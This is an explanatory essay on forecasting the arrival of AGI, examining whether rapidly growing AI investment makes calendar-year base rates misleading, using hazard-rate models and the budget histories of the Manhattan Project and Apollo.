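# Does rapidly growing AI investment set AGI apart from fixed-effort programs?

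## The argument and what it claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some forecasts of its arrival extrapolate from the performance of current AI systems. Others are based on how long earlier ambitious technologies took to build and how many of the attempts failed. To make a historical forecast, a forecaster picks a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and calculates how often the outcome occurred in it, which is the *base rate*.

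Suppose a forecaster collects ten large technical programs that ran for a combined 200 years, and finds that five reached their goal. Five successes in 200 program-years is 2.5% a year. If AGI research has the same yearly chance, the chance that it succeeds within ten years is about 22%. These numbers are invented, but people do reason about AGI this way. A base rate expressed as a chance of success per year is a *calendar rate*.

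One objection to such forecasts is that the money, people and computing power going into AI grow so fast that a year of AI research is not comparable to a year of the older programs. If that is right, the 22% is wrong, and it could be too high at some times and too low at others.

### What a calendar rate assumes

Tom Davidson (2021) worked through a calendar rate for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event when all we have is a record of past successes and failures. He treats each year since 1956, the conventional founding date of AI as a field, as one *trial* that might have produced AGI. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and the rule initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N failures in a row, the chance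 of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2).

By the start of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the formula gives it a 1/66 chance, or about 1.5%, of succeeding in the next year. The chance over the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is about 20%. Davidson does not accept this figure because the same formula implies that the founders of the field had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. He replaces that starting assumption with one drawn from reference classes, such as technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build.

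Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, or repeated tosses of one biased coin. Each year counts as one toss regardless of how much anyone spent, so 1957 counts as much as 2019.

A trial can also be something other than a year. Davidson also runs versions of his model that define a trial as a percentage increase in researcher-years or in *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train AI systems or run experiments on them. This gives an *effort-based rate*, which is the chance of success per unit of some input or per percentage increase in it.

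### The premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Forecasters usually state base rates per calendar year.
2. This is harmless only if yearly effort is roughly constant.
3. The inputs to AI grow several-fold a year.
4. Success depends on the effort spent, not on the time passed.
5. So a calendar rate that comes from programs with constant effort is misleading about AGI.

The second premise is close to arithmetic. A *fixed-effort program* is one whose yearly resources stay roughly constant. If it employs 1,000 researchers every year, "2.5% a year" and "2.5% per thousand researcher-years" are equivalent, so a forecaster can use either. If the number of researchers grows, the two statements are no longer equivalent, and at most one of them can be right.

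The third premise is empirical, and it is better supported for some inputs than for others. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), estimates that total compute for training and running AI is growing threefold a year. The research workforce is also growing quickly, but more slowly than compute.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended something like it in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He doesn't think the record supports very well the intuition some people have that progress depends on time rather than on how many people work on a problem at once. His main example is solar power. Costs in many industries fall in a regular way as cumulative production rises, and climate advocates who knew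 this correctly predicted that solar panels would become drastically cheaper as investment grew.

Investment made solar panels cheaper, which is decent evidence that effort produces improvement. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because solar panels already worked when the money arrived, whereas a forecast of AGI concerns when something will work for the first time.

Some of the waiting may also be impossible to shorten with more investment. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years on any budget. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says AI progress could be slower than it expects if AI can't learn many important tasks without years of gathering data from real use. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, points to the gap between GPT-4 and o1, the first OpenAI model whose training centred on reasoning through problems with checkable answers.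 The idea looks simple in retrospect, but by his count it took two years to get working, even though the field had plenty of resources.

This suggests that the fourth premise is too absolute, though it doesn't show that only time matters. The defensible version seems to be that more effort per year brings success closer by some amount.

The premise that success depends on effort also doesn't specify which increases in effort count equally. Each additional researcher-year might count the same, so that the ten-thousandth contributes as much as the tenth. Or each doubling might count the same, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 contributes as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. These interpretations can give very different forecasts. The two best-known versions of the argument use proportional increases, like the second interpretation.

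### Shulman and Aschenbrenner

Shulman's version begins with how much compute AGI could need. At the low end, he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build AGI with the computation a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, which is about what the early researchers had. For the high end he uses evolution, which produced human intelligence by brute force, and it seems implausible to him that engineers couldn't do better than that. These bounds are many *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, apart, and in the 2000s he saw little reason to favour one order of magnitude in that range over another. So he spread his probability roughly evenly across the range, with some on 10^25 operations, some on 10^30 and some on 10^35.

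On this view, the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude of compute AI developers cover in that year. Shulman cites Epoch's data on the compute behind machine-learning systems since 1952, which by his recollection span more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps 24. A little over half of that growth took the 58 years to 2010, and the rest took the next thirteen, a pace about four times as fast. He expected the current scale-up to cover something like half of the remaining orders of magnitude within ten years or so. If the probability of AGI is spread evenly across them, about half of it falls in those ten years. This estimate is conditional on AGI being possible at all, which he thinks likely. He regarded the rapid advances of language models as further support.

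But investment can't keep growing this fast, because the growth comes from moving resources into AI from elsewhere. AI is taking a growing share of the economy's spending, of chip production, and of physicists and computer scientists who used to work on other things, and those shares can only grow so far. Shulman told Patel that this shift is "a one-time thing", after which further growth depends on slower general economic and population growth. He therefore concentrates his probability of AGI in the following ten years, compared with the rest of the century.

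Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches the same conclusion by a different route in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He writes that he used to distrust short timelines because they put so much probability on the present decade, which looked like the familiar mistake of thinking one's own time is special. If nobody knew what AGI would take, he reasoned, the probability should be spread over many decades. He came to think it should instead be spread over orders of magnitude of *effective compute*, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from *algorithmic progress* (better methods that achieve the same result with less compute).

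In its heyday, Moore's law delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. Aschenbrenner estimates that AI will get through about five in four years, and more than ten over the decade as a whole. He then goes through the sources of that growth and argues that each one is largely a one-off:

- Spending can go from a million dollars on a model to a cluster worth $100 billion or $1 trillion, and after that it is limited by an economy that grows about 2% a year. At 2%, a tenfold increase takes 116 years.
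- Chip designers have gained a lot by specialising hardware for AI and using less precise number formats. Once the chips are fully specialised, that gain is spent.
- Algorithmic progress should slow when most of the technical talent that could move into AI has already moved. He calls this the least certain of his projections.

Aschenbrenner therefore uses the heading "It's this decade or bust", though his claim is milder than that. He allows that people can reasonably disagree about the median date for AGI, since it depends on how hard they think the problem is, but he insists that the modal year, the single most likely one, is somewhere around the end of this decade. The two dates can be far apart. Someone who gives AGI a 35% chance this decade and spreads the other 65% evenly over the following century has a modal year in this decade and a median more than twenty years after the decade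 ends.

Aschenbrenner and Shulman forecast slightly different milestones, neither of which is exactly AGI as defined above. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Shulman mostly means AI that can speed up AI research enough to set off a feedback loop, which he says doesn't require human-level ability across the board. Both milestones are lower than AGI, or at least narrower, so their dates should be somewhat earlier than dates for AGI.

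### The chance falls as well as rises

People tend to cite this argument as a reason to expect AGI soon, but it is equally a reason to think AGI less likely in any given year once the growth ends. Suppose, for example, that ten orders of magnitude remain, that the requirement for AGI is equally likely to fall in any of them, and that developers cover half an order a year for ten years. The chance of AGI is 5% in the first year and rises to about 9% in the tenth, as failures rule out the lower part of the range. If growth then slows to a tenth of an order a year, with five orders left, the yearly chance drops to 2%.

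Compared with the forecaster's rate, the flat calendar rate of 2.5% is too low by a factor of two at the start of the boom and nearly four at the end, and slightly too high afterwards. Anyone who rejects the calendar rate because inputs are growing has to accept both the higher rate during the boom and the lower one after it.

A person can accept these claims without being optimistic about current systems. Patel wrote his 2025 essay to explain why he expected AGI later than many of his guests did, chiefly because language models don't learn on the job as people do. He still adopts "this decade or bust", though he adds that he really means a lower probability per year. His reason is that the growth of training compute cannot continue past 2030, after which "the yearly probability of AGI craters". 80,000 Hours also rejects the assumption that AGI is about as likely in one five-year period as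 in the next. It expects the yearly chance to fall substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by some point between 2028 and 2032.

That last condition is an exception to the argument, and Shulman's version includes it too. If AI systems take over enough of the research, the supply of research labour no longer depends on how many people are left to recruit, and the slowdown may not come. The predicted fall in the yearly chance assumes that AI systems haven't taken over that much of the research.

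### What would follow from the premises

Shulman took his range from biology, and Aschenbrenner was arguing against his own earlier view. Neither was responding to a base rate drawn from a table of past technical programs, so their statements don't settle how the growth of AI's inputs affects such a base rate. People who cite that growth against base rates may be drawing any of three conclusions.

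The most radical conclusion is that AGI does not belong in the reference class. On this view, past programs were a different kind of undertaking, so their record is no evidence about AGI, and the forecaster should set the 2.5% aside and reason from something else. A more modest conclusion is that AGI stays in the class but the forecaster should count effort instead of years. That means working out how much effort each past program took to succeed or fail, and applying the resulting rate to the effort going into AI. A third possibility is that the correction is real but too small to matter, because the error from counting in years is smaller than the uncertainty about which programs to count and how much extra effort speeds up progress.

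The five premises, if true, support changing the measure, because they show that the current unit is faulty. Rejecting the class altogether requires a further premise, that no unit makes the old programs comparable with AI. That claim is much stronger and needs its own evidence. A weak form of the fourth premise, in which extra effort helps only a little, is compatible with the view that the correction is negligible.

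To choose among these it isn't enough to show that AI differs from earlier programs. Every case differs from every other in countless ways, and if any striking difference were enough, no reference class would ever have a second member. Insurers face this problem daily. They price smokers and non-smokers separately because the two groups die at different rates, and they ignore eye colour because it doesn't predict death, however easy it is to observe. The same test works for technical programs: **a difference takes a case out of a class only if, among past cases, that difference changed how often or how soon they succeeded.**

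For AI, the difference in question is growth of effort. The test therefore requires some evidence that past programs whose resources grew quickly succeeded more often or sooner than programs whose resources stayed flat. Growth is separate from size, since a program of any size can have flat or fast-growing resources, and only growth breaks the link between years and effort that the second premise describes.

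The test has two weaknesses. First, if no past program grew as fast as AI has, the record can show only the effects of slower growth, and applying it to AI requires extrapolation. Second, governments and investors put more money into programs that already seem to be working, so growing budgets could be correlated with success even if the extra money did very little.

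## How the unit of effort changes the probability

"The chance of success in year 50" can mean two things. Suppose a program has a flat 2% chance of succeeding each year. Before it starts, its chance of succeeding in its fiftieth year is 0.7%, because it will probably have succeeded earlier. But if it reaches its fiftieth year without success, its chance in that year is 2%.

The 2% is the *hazard rate*, the chance of success now, given none so far. *Chapter 14 Survival Models*, a textbook chapter, defines it as h(t) = f(t)/S(t). In this case, f(t) is the probability density of success at time t, and S(t) is the probability that success hasn't happened by then.

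If the hazard over some period adds up to H, the chance of no success in that period is e^(−H). Growing effort therefore affects a forecast only by changing the hazard.

### Three assumptions about the hazard

Let r(t) be a program's effort per year at time t, and R(t) its *cumulative effort*, everything it has spent since it began.

If the rate of success is set per calendar year, the hazard is a constant, a. The chance of no success in t years is then e^(−at), which doesn't depend on effort.

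Suppose instead that each unit of effort has the same small chance, b, of producing success. The hazard is b·r(t), so doubling the yearly effort doubles the hazard. If effort grows exponentially from a starting level r₀ at rate g, the hazard is b·r₀·e^(gt), which also grows exponentially. This gives a Gompertz distribution, which was first used to describe how human death rates rise with age. The chance of no success by time t is exp(−(b·r₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)). It stays near 1 while effort is small, then falls toward 0 within a few doublings of effort, so most of the probability of success lies in a short window.

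The third assumption is that each doubling of cumulative effort has the same chance of success, whether it takes a month or a century. The hazard is then proportional to the percentage that this year's work adds to the total, which makes it c·r(t)/R(t) for some constant c. As cumulative effort rises from R₀ to R, the chance of no success is (R₀/R)^c, as in a Pareto distribution. The chance of success in each doubling is therefore 1 − 2^(−c).

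### A worked example

A hypothetical program has spent 1 unit of effort a year for 20 years without success. A unit could be a million dollars or a thousand researcher-years. The program then triples its effort every year, spending 3, 9, 27 and 81 units. That adds 120 units in four years and raises the total from 20 to 140.

At 2% per year, the chance of four more failures is 0.98^4, or 92%, so the chance of success is about 8%. At 2% per unit, the chance of 120 more failures is 0.98^120, or 9%, so the chance of success is about 91%. Going from 20 units to 140 is 2.8 doublings. At 20% per doubling, the chance of failure is 0.8^2.8, or 53%, so the chance of success is about 47%.

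| Constant chance | Trials so far | Trials in the next four years | Chance of success in four years | Same, if effort had stayed at 1 unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% per year | 20 | 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% per unit of effort | 20 | 120 | 91% | 8% |
| 20% per doubling of cumulative effort | 4.3, counting from the first unit | 2.8 | 47% | 6% |

The three assumptions give nearly the same probability of success for the program before it started to grow. In its twentieth year, the chance was 2% on the first two and 1.6% on the third. They also give nearly the same probability if future effort stays flat, as the last column shows, so almost all of the difference between them comes from growth.

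Davidson points out that counting trials in months instead of years doesn't change the probability, as long as the chance per trial shrinks to match. The next four years still contain a fifth as many trials as the past. Counting in units of effort does change the probability, because the next four years then contain six times as many trials as the past.

The 91% is too high if the 2% is only a best guess, because each failure is a reason to lower the 2%. Laplace's rule makes this correction. The chance of success per unit of effort starts at 1/50, then falls to 1/51 after one failure, 1/52 after two, and so on. The chance of 120 failures in a row is then 49/169, or 29%, so the chance of success is 71% instead of 91%. The same correction barely changes the per-year figure, because only four trials are involved.

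### Steady growth can leave the yearly chance constant

On the per-doubling assumption, the invented program's chance is about 4% in the first year of growth, then 10%, 18% and 24%. If effort kept tripling, the yearly chance would level off at just under 30%. After a few years, the original 20 units would be a tiny share of the total, so cumulative effort would also triple each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. The rise in the first few years comes from the switch from flat effort to fast growth.

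The per-doubling assumption requires a change to the objection's second premise, which holds that a calendar rate is harmless only if yearly effort is roughly constant. Under that assumption, a calendar rate works well when effort grows at a steady percentage but fails for a fixed-effort program. At 1 unit a year, each year adds a smaller percentage to total effort than the one before, so the yearly chance of success falls from 1.6% in the twentieth year to 0.3% in the hundredth.

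So growing inputs set AI apart only if they grow faster than the inputs of the programs in the reference class. Suppose those programs grew 5% a year for a long time and succeeded at a rate of 2.5% a year. A new program that also grows 5% a year has the same 2.5% chance each year, so it needs no correction. One that grows 10% a year goes through nearly twice as many doublings in the same time, and its yearly chance is about 4.8%. One that triples every year has a yearly chance of about 43%. The correction can therefore be small or large, depending on the gap between the two growth rates.

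### What past failures reveal

Under the per-unit assumption, the past failures of a program that has grown quickly are very weak evidence about whether it will succeed. Nearly all of its effort is recent or still to come, so its early decades contain few trials.

In the invented program, two decades of failure are only weak evidence against the 2% chance per unit. A much more pessimistic rate of 0.09% would lower the four-year chance from 91% to about 10%. Yet twenty units of failure had a 67% chance of happening under the optimistic rate and a 98% chance under the pessimistic one, so a forecaster who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the pessimistic one by only about 60 to 40.

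Davidson found an extreme version of this when he counted each researcher-year as one trial, let the number of researchers grow exponentially and left the chance of success per trial uncertain. The model's probability of success in the next year is then as high after 1,000 years of failure, or even a million, as it ever was. If cumulative effort doubles every year, for example, the coming year contains as many trials as the whole of the past. Laplace's rule gives roughly a 50% chance of success within as many trials as have already failed, whatever that number is. Davidson considers this result unreasonable, which is one reason he defines trials as percentage increases instead.

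Failures during the period of rapid growth are much more informative. Suppose a forecaster gives the three assumptions equal weight when the tripling starts. The chance of success in four years is 8% under the per-year assumption, 91% under the per-unit assumption and 47% under the per-doubling assumption, which averages to 49%. If the four years pass without success, the weight on the per-unit assumption drops from a third to about 6%, because failure had only a 9% chance under that assumption. The weight on the per-year assumption rises to about 60%, and the weight on the per-doubling assumption stays near a third.

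### What happens when effort stops growing

Suppose the hypothetical program stops growing after the fourth year but keeps spending 81 units a year. On the per-doubling assumption, its yearly chance falls from about 24% in the last year of growth to about 14% in the next. A decade after that, it is 2.6%, not much above the 1.6% it was before the boom, even though the program still spends 81 times as much as it did then.

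With constant effort of r per year, cumulative effort after t years is R₀ + rt, so the hazard is c·r/(R₀ + rt), which is close to c/t when t is large. Davidson says of his percentage-based trials that, on a long plateau, a new 1% trial occurs only when the number of years has grown by 1%.

Under the other two assumptions, the yearly chance does not fall when investment stops growing. At 2% per year, it is the same whether or not investment grows. At 2% per unit, 81 units a year give a yearly chance of about 81%, which holds as long as spending stays at that level. Someone who uses a constant chance per unit to argue that AGI is likely soon can't also claim that the yearly chance will collapse when investment levels off.

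Diminishing returns within a year are not enough to produce the fall either. Returns must also diminish across years, as earlier work uses up the easier opportunities. Davidson also tried a definition in which the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year. Each additional researcher then adds fewer trials, but previous years' work does not reduce the number of trials in the current year. If the number of researchers plateaus, the chance of a trial succeeding therefore applies to the same number of trials each year.

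Even then, an upper limit on the difficulty can cancel most of the decline. Suppose a forecaster is sure that 640 units will be enough, five doublings beyond the first 20, and assigns 20% of the probability to each doubling. When growth stops, the yearly chance of success falls from 36% to 30%, stays near that level for a couple of years and then climbs, because each year without success leaves less of the range to cover. The long decline appears only if most of the range is still ahead when growth ends. In the earlier example of compute requirements spread over ten orders of magnitude, five orders remained at that point, and covering them at a tenth of an order a year would take half a century.

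### When each assumption is reasonable

The per-unit assumption with a known rate suits problems whose rough difficulty people already know. A drug company that screens compounds at a well-established hit rate can double its expected hits by testing twice as many. Even a 2% chance per unit is a strong claim about difficulty, because it implies a 70% chance that the total effort required, counted from the start, lies between about 13 and 130 units, a tenfold range.

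For many research problems, nobody can say with much precision how many resources a solution will take. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt contrasts giving every child a laptop, which is hard but possible to cost, with building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine. In his model, a problem is solved completely once the resources spent on it reach a threshold, D, and not at all before then. He counts the order of magnitude of D as unknown if no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing it, though he treats the 30% as adjustable.

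With that much uncertainty, the probability can't be concentrated anywhere on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt suggests approximating it as flat. If D lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success before spending z is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Each doubling of resources within the range adds the same amount to this chance, as estimated at the outset. After failures, the chance of success per doubling rises as spending approaches the upper end of the range, as it did with the 640-unit limit. A Pareto distribution has no upper end, so its chance per doubling stays the same after any number of failures.

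The 20% chance per doubling in the worked example is on the confident side by this standard, because it implies a 52% chance of success over the next factor of ten. A 10% chance per doubling meets the 30% test almost exactly, and it lowers the four-year chance from 47% to 26%. So people who agree to count in doublings can still disagree widely about the chance of success.

A commenter in *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, raised a fair objection by asking why anyone should expect problem difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt's case rests on ignorance about a problem, which is not evidence about how hard such problems turn out to be. He suggests estimating the distribution's shape from a broad class of solved problems, which again requires a reference class.

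He also gives cases where the approximation fails. If a project includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of effort, it can't succeed before then, and the probability may cluster just above that figure. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the probability spikes there. And a Pareto distribution always leaves some chance of success in the next minute, even when researchers can see that they aren't that close. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen dealt with this last problem by applying the distribution to the time until people have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI, instead of the time until AGI arrives.

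Davidson bases his derivation on an economic model of research, Ȧ = δ·L·A^φ, rather than on ignorance alone. Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ its rate of improvement, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Past progress makes present research easier if the exponent φ is positive and harder if it is negative. As long as φ is below 1, the level of technology is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Every 1% increase in cumulative effort therefore improves the technology by a fixed percentage. If equal percentage improvements are equally likely to be the one that yields AGI, then so are equal percentage increases in effort.

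A lower φ reduces the chance per doubling but doesn't change the pattern. If φ were 1, each unit of effort would improve the technology by the same percentage, and the derivation would give a constant chance per unit. Studies of research productivity can estimate φ. The claim about equal percentage improvements is harder to check, since it concerns how far away an unbuilt technology is.

When success depends on a series of steps that each take a fixed time, like the five-year medical trial mentioned earlier, years are the right unit for at least part of the wait. The chance of success still isn't the same every year, because it is zero until the last step could be finished.

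Davidson simulated a model in which AGI needs ten steps and at most one can be finished in any trial. He kept the chance of AGI in the first 100 years the same as in his simpler model. The yearly chance starts much lower, overtakes the simpler model's after about 50 years and then stays within a factor of about two of it. The two models end up close because the number of steps remaining is uncertain, and after 50 years there may be only one. Good evidence that several slow steps remained would make the chance of AGI in the near future much lower.

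### Choosing a unit from data

Statisticians face the same choice when they study how long machines and people last. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, observe that reliability studies often have more than one plausible scale for measuring time to failure. For an aircraft, engineers consider age, flight hours and number of landings all important. They could calculate the chance of failure per year, per flight hour or per landing, and an aircraft that is young on one scale may be old on another.

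One family of methods, called "collapsible models", treats accumulated exposure as an alternative measure of age. Duchesne's *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models, Multiple Time Scales* describes these models and cites their use for the lifetimes of miners exposed to asbestos dust. In a collapsible model, a miner's chance of having survived depends on age and total exposure so far, not on when the exposure occurred. Effort-based forecasts of AGI usually ignore elapsed time as well. They treat 120 units of research as equally productive whether the program does them over four years or over 120, an assumption that fails when some of the steps take a fixed time.

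A forecaster can also combine several inputs into one measure of effort. In *Multiple time scales in survival analysis*, Duchesne considers models that combine several measures of usage into a single scale. Davidson similarly suggests, as future work on AI, defining a trial as a 1% increase in a weighted combination of research labour and compute.

Some aircraft fly long routes and rarely land, while others make short hops all day, so failure records can show which measure, such as flight hours or landings, best predicts failure. If every aircraft flew exactly 3,000 hours a year, nobody could use the records to separate wear from flying and wear from age. The same problem arises with a reference class made up entirely of programs that each spent 1 unit a year. A success rate of 2% a year fits the per-year and per-unit assumptions equally well, and over a few decades it would be hard to rule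 out the per-doubling assumption. Yet the invented program's chance of success ranges from 8% to 91% depending on which of the three is used. A forecaster needs programs whose effort rose or fell sharply while they were running to tell which assumption fits best.

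## Manhattan and Apollo: successful programs whose effort was not fixed

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon, are standard examples of ambitious technical programs that reached their goals, and almost any reference class of such programs would include them. Their budgets grew several-fold in a year or two, levelled off and then fell. A forecaster therefore cannot reject their record as a guide to AGI on the grounds that their effort was fixed while AI's is growing fast.

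### How fast the budgets rose and fell

Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission lists the Manhattan Project's monthly spending. Stan Norris, who wrote a book about the project's head, General Leslie Groves, copied the figures into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs Apollo's annual spending from the budget documents NASA sent to Congress. Its totals include facilities and staff as well as rockets and spacecraft. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation.

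| Year of program | Manhattan, calendar years | Change | Apollo, fiscal years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1942: $16 million | | 1960: $57 million | |
| 2 | 1943: $345 million | ×21 | 1961: $299 million | ×5.2 |
| 3 | 1944: $939 million | ×2.7 | 1962: $881 million | ×2.9 |
| 4 | 1945: $610 million | ×0.65 | 1963: $2,001 million | ×2.3 |
| 5 | 1946: $281 million | ×0.46 | 1964: $3,173 million | ×1.6 |
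| 6 | | | 1965: $3,197 million | ×1.01 |
| 7 | | | 1966: $3,334 million | ×1.04 |
| 8 | | | 1967: $3,375 million | ×1.01 |
| 9 | | | 1968: $3,005 million | ×0.89 |
| 10 | | | 1969: $2,454 million | ×0.82 |
| 11 | | | 1970: $1,934 million | ×0.79 |
| 12 | | | 1971: $1,112 million | ×0.58 |
| 13 | | | 1972: $775 million | ×0.70 |
| 14 | | | 1973: $180 million | ×0.23 |

The 21-fold jump in Manhattan's spending in its second year is partly a result of how the accounts were kept. The 1942 accounts begin in August, and according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, the August entry includes everything the government had spent on earlier research. A fairer comparison is between the first half of 1943 ($61 million) and the first half of 1944 ($446 million), when spending grew sevenfold. Spending then stayed roughly level through 1944, with a peak of $111 million in August.

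Apollo's growth was slower but lasted longer. In May 1961, five weeks before the fiscal year ended, President Kennedy asked for a Moon landing, so fiscal 1961 is a reasonable baseline. By fiscal 1964, spending was 10.6 times as high, having grown about 2.2-fold per year. It then stayed nearly flat until 1967. NASA as a whole grew similarly. The agency it replaced had a budget of about $100 million in 1958, and by 1967 NASA was spending more than $5 billion a year (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, 1976).

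The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a study for the US Congress. In those years, Manhattan took 1% of federal spending and Apollo 2.2%. Stine gives Manhattan's peak year as 1946, but this appears to be a mistake. The monthly accounts and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* both show the peak in 1944, and the 0.4% figure fits that year.

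Her Apollo figures come from an older NASA table that Dreier advises against using. Among other errors, it lists no money for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. Using Dreier's figure for 1966 raises Apollo's share of federal spending to about 2.4% and hardly changes its share of GDP.

The workforces grew quickly too. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, found in a personnel report that Manhattan had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after the project began. Turnover was high, averaging 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site, and he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945.

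Apollo's contractors employed 36,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Their workforce grew about 1.6-fold a year, more slowly than the budget.

The 80,000 Hours estimate that AI's total compute is growing threefold a year falls between Apollo's early growth and Manhattan's, so rapid growth alone doesn't separate AGI research from these two programs. A calendar rate based only on programs like them would therefore need little correction for AI's growth rate. AI's growth is more unusual for how long it has lasted. Manhattan's surge took about a year and a half and Apollo's about four years, whereas by Shulman's account AI's training compute has been growing at its faster pace since about 2010.

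### Both succeeded after the growth stopped

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in July 1945, when its monthly spending was 42% of the peak. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, after two years of falling budgets. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* reports that NASA's workforce, including people in industry and universities, peaked at 433,000 and had fallen by 190,000 by 1969.

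The timing of these successes doesn't fit a constant chance of success per doubling of cumulative effort. Apollo's cumulative spending doubled about 4.2 times between mid-1961 and mid-1964, but only 1.8 times in the next five years. If each doubling had the same chance of success, a landing would have been more likely in the first period. But a landing was impossible then, and Apollo didn't carry anyone into space until 1968. Manhattan's cumulative spending doubled 4.5 times during 1943, while the plants to make the bomb's fuel were still being built, and 2.2 times in the following eighteen months.

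Both programs had to finish large tasks before they could succeed, which is one of Cotton-Barratt's exceptions to his approximation. Much of Apollo's spending in 1963 went into facilities and rockets that contributed to the landing in 1969. AI investment has a similar but probably shorter delay, because a developer has to build a data centre before training a model in it. Because of this delay, the yearly chance of AGI would stay high for a while before falling if investment levelled off.

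### What the planners knew

If growth doesn't separate AGI from these programs, scientific understanding might. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argue that the money spent on the bomb paid off because the scientists already understood the principles. By 1942 they could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including work on fission. They knew that enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space would explode.

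The remaining problems were difficult but specific. The project had to separate uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, manufacture enough plutonium, and find a way to detonate the plutonium. Martin and Halina say that researchers have no comparable understanding of intelligence. Researchers also do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, whereas everyone at the first bomb test knew at once that the bomb worked.

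The Manhattan Project faced plenty of uncertainty even though its principles were known. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes because it had to move quickly. Stine reports an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project spent $1.3 billion in those years, nearly nine times as much, without producing a bomb.

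Apollo's planners also faced open questions, but engineers could see what they needed to find out and could build probes to do it. Dreier (2026) recalls in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that some scientists worried astronauts would sink into the lunar surface as if into quicksand. NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to study the Moon, for about $12 billion in today's money.

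The bomb's planners were wrong about the cost by roughly an order of magnitude. The uncertainty about AGI is much larger, with Shulman spreading his probability over many orders of magnitude of compute. Knowing the principles behind a program narrows the range of effort it might need, so a large budget is more likely to cover it.

One reply is that developers may not need to understand intelligence to build it, since evolution, the high end of Shulman's range, produced it without any understanding. But that doesn't make the required effort much easier to estimate, because nobody knows how much more efficient engineers can be than evolution.

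### Who directed the work and who paid

Manhattan and Apollo each had one directing body and one customer, the US government. Each also had a single, specific goal, according to Stine. Manhattan was to build a bomb, and Apollo was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them back. Politicians decided each goal was worth the price and funded it. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls essentially a blank check, though they knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. The spending also had a natural end. NASA requested no money for Apollo for fiscal 1974 because the program had met its objectives, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

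AI has several competing developers, funded mostly by private investors. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, contrast the bomb, which had a single use, with AGI, which they expect to be valuable in many fields. AI developers can therefore sell systems that fall short of AGI and use the revenue to build better ones. The Manhattan Project could not raise money this way because an unfinished bomb had no buyers. But private investors can withdraw when returns disappoint, even if the research is on course, whereas Manhattan and Apollo kept their funding until they succeeded.

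These differences matter more for how long AI's resources are likely to keep growing than for whether another dollar of research brings success closer.

### Whether money bought speed

A common explanation for these successes is that more money could speed up the work because most of what remained was engineering. Manhattan's spending supports this. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) calculates that about 80% of the money went to plants that produced the bomb's fuel and 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He suggests that the project was more industrial production than scientific research.

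The project's accounts also suggest how it used money to save time. It built three uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, each using a different method. Two cost $512 million and $478 million, and the third was much smaller. Meanwhile it spent $390 million at Hanford on plutonium, an alternative fuel, and $27 million on heavy-water plants as a backup for the Hanford reactors. A program with less money would have had to try some of these approaches one after another, and might have lost years on one that failed.

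Wartime Britain is a rough comparison. Its scientists made significant theoretical contributions, but the country lacked the resources for a full program while it was fighting for survival, according to a history by the US Department of Energy (2010). In Wellerstein's view, German scientists were wrong about several things but not too far behind, and the decisive difference was that Germany never came close to an industrial program. So at least some countries with much of the necessary physics failed to get a bomb when they couldn't or didn't pay for the factories.

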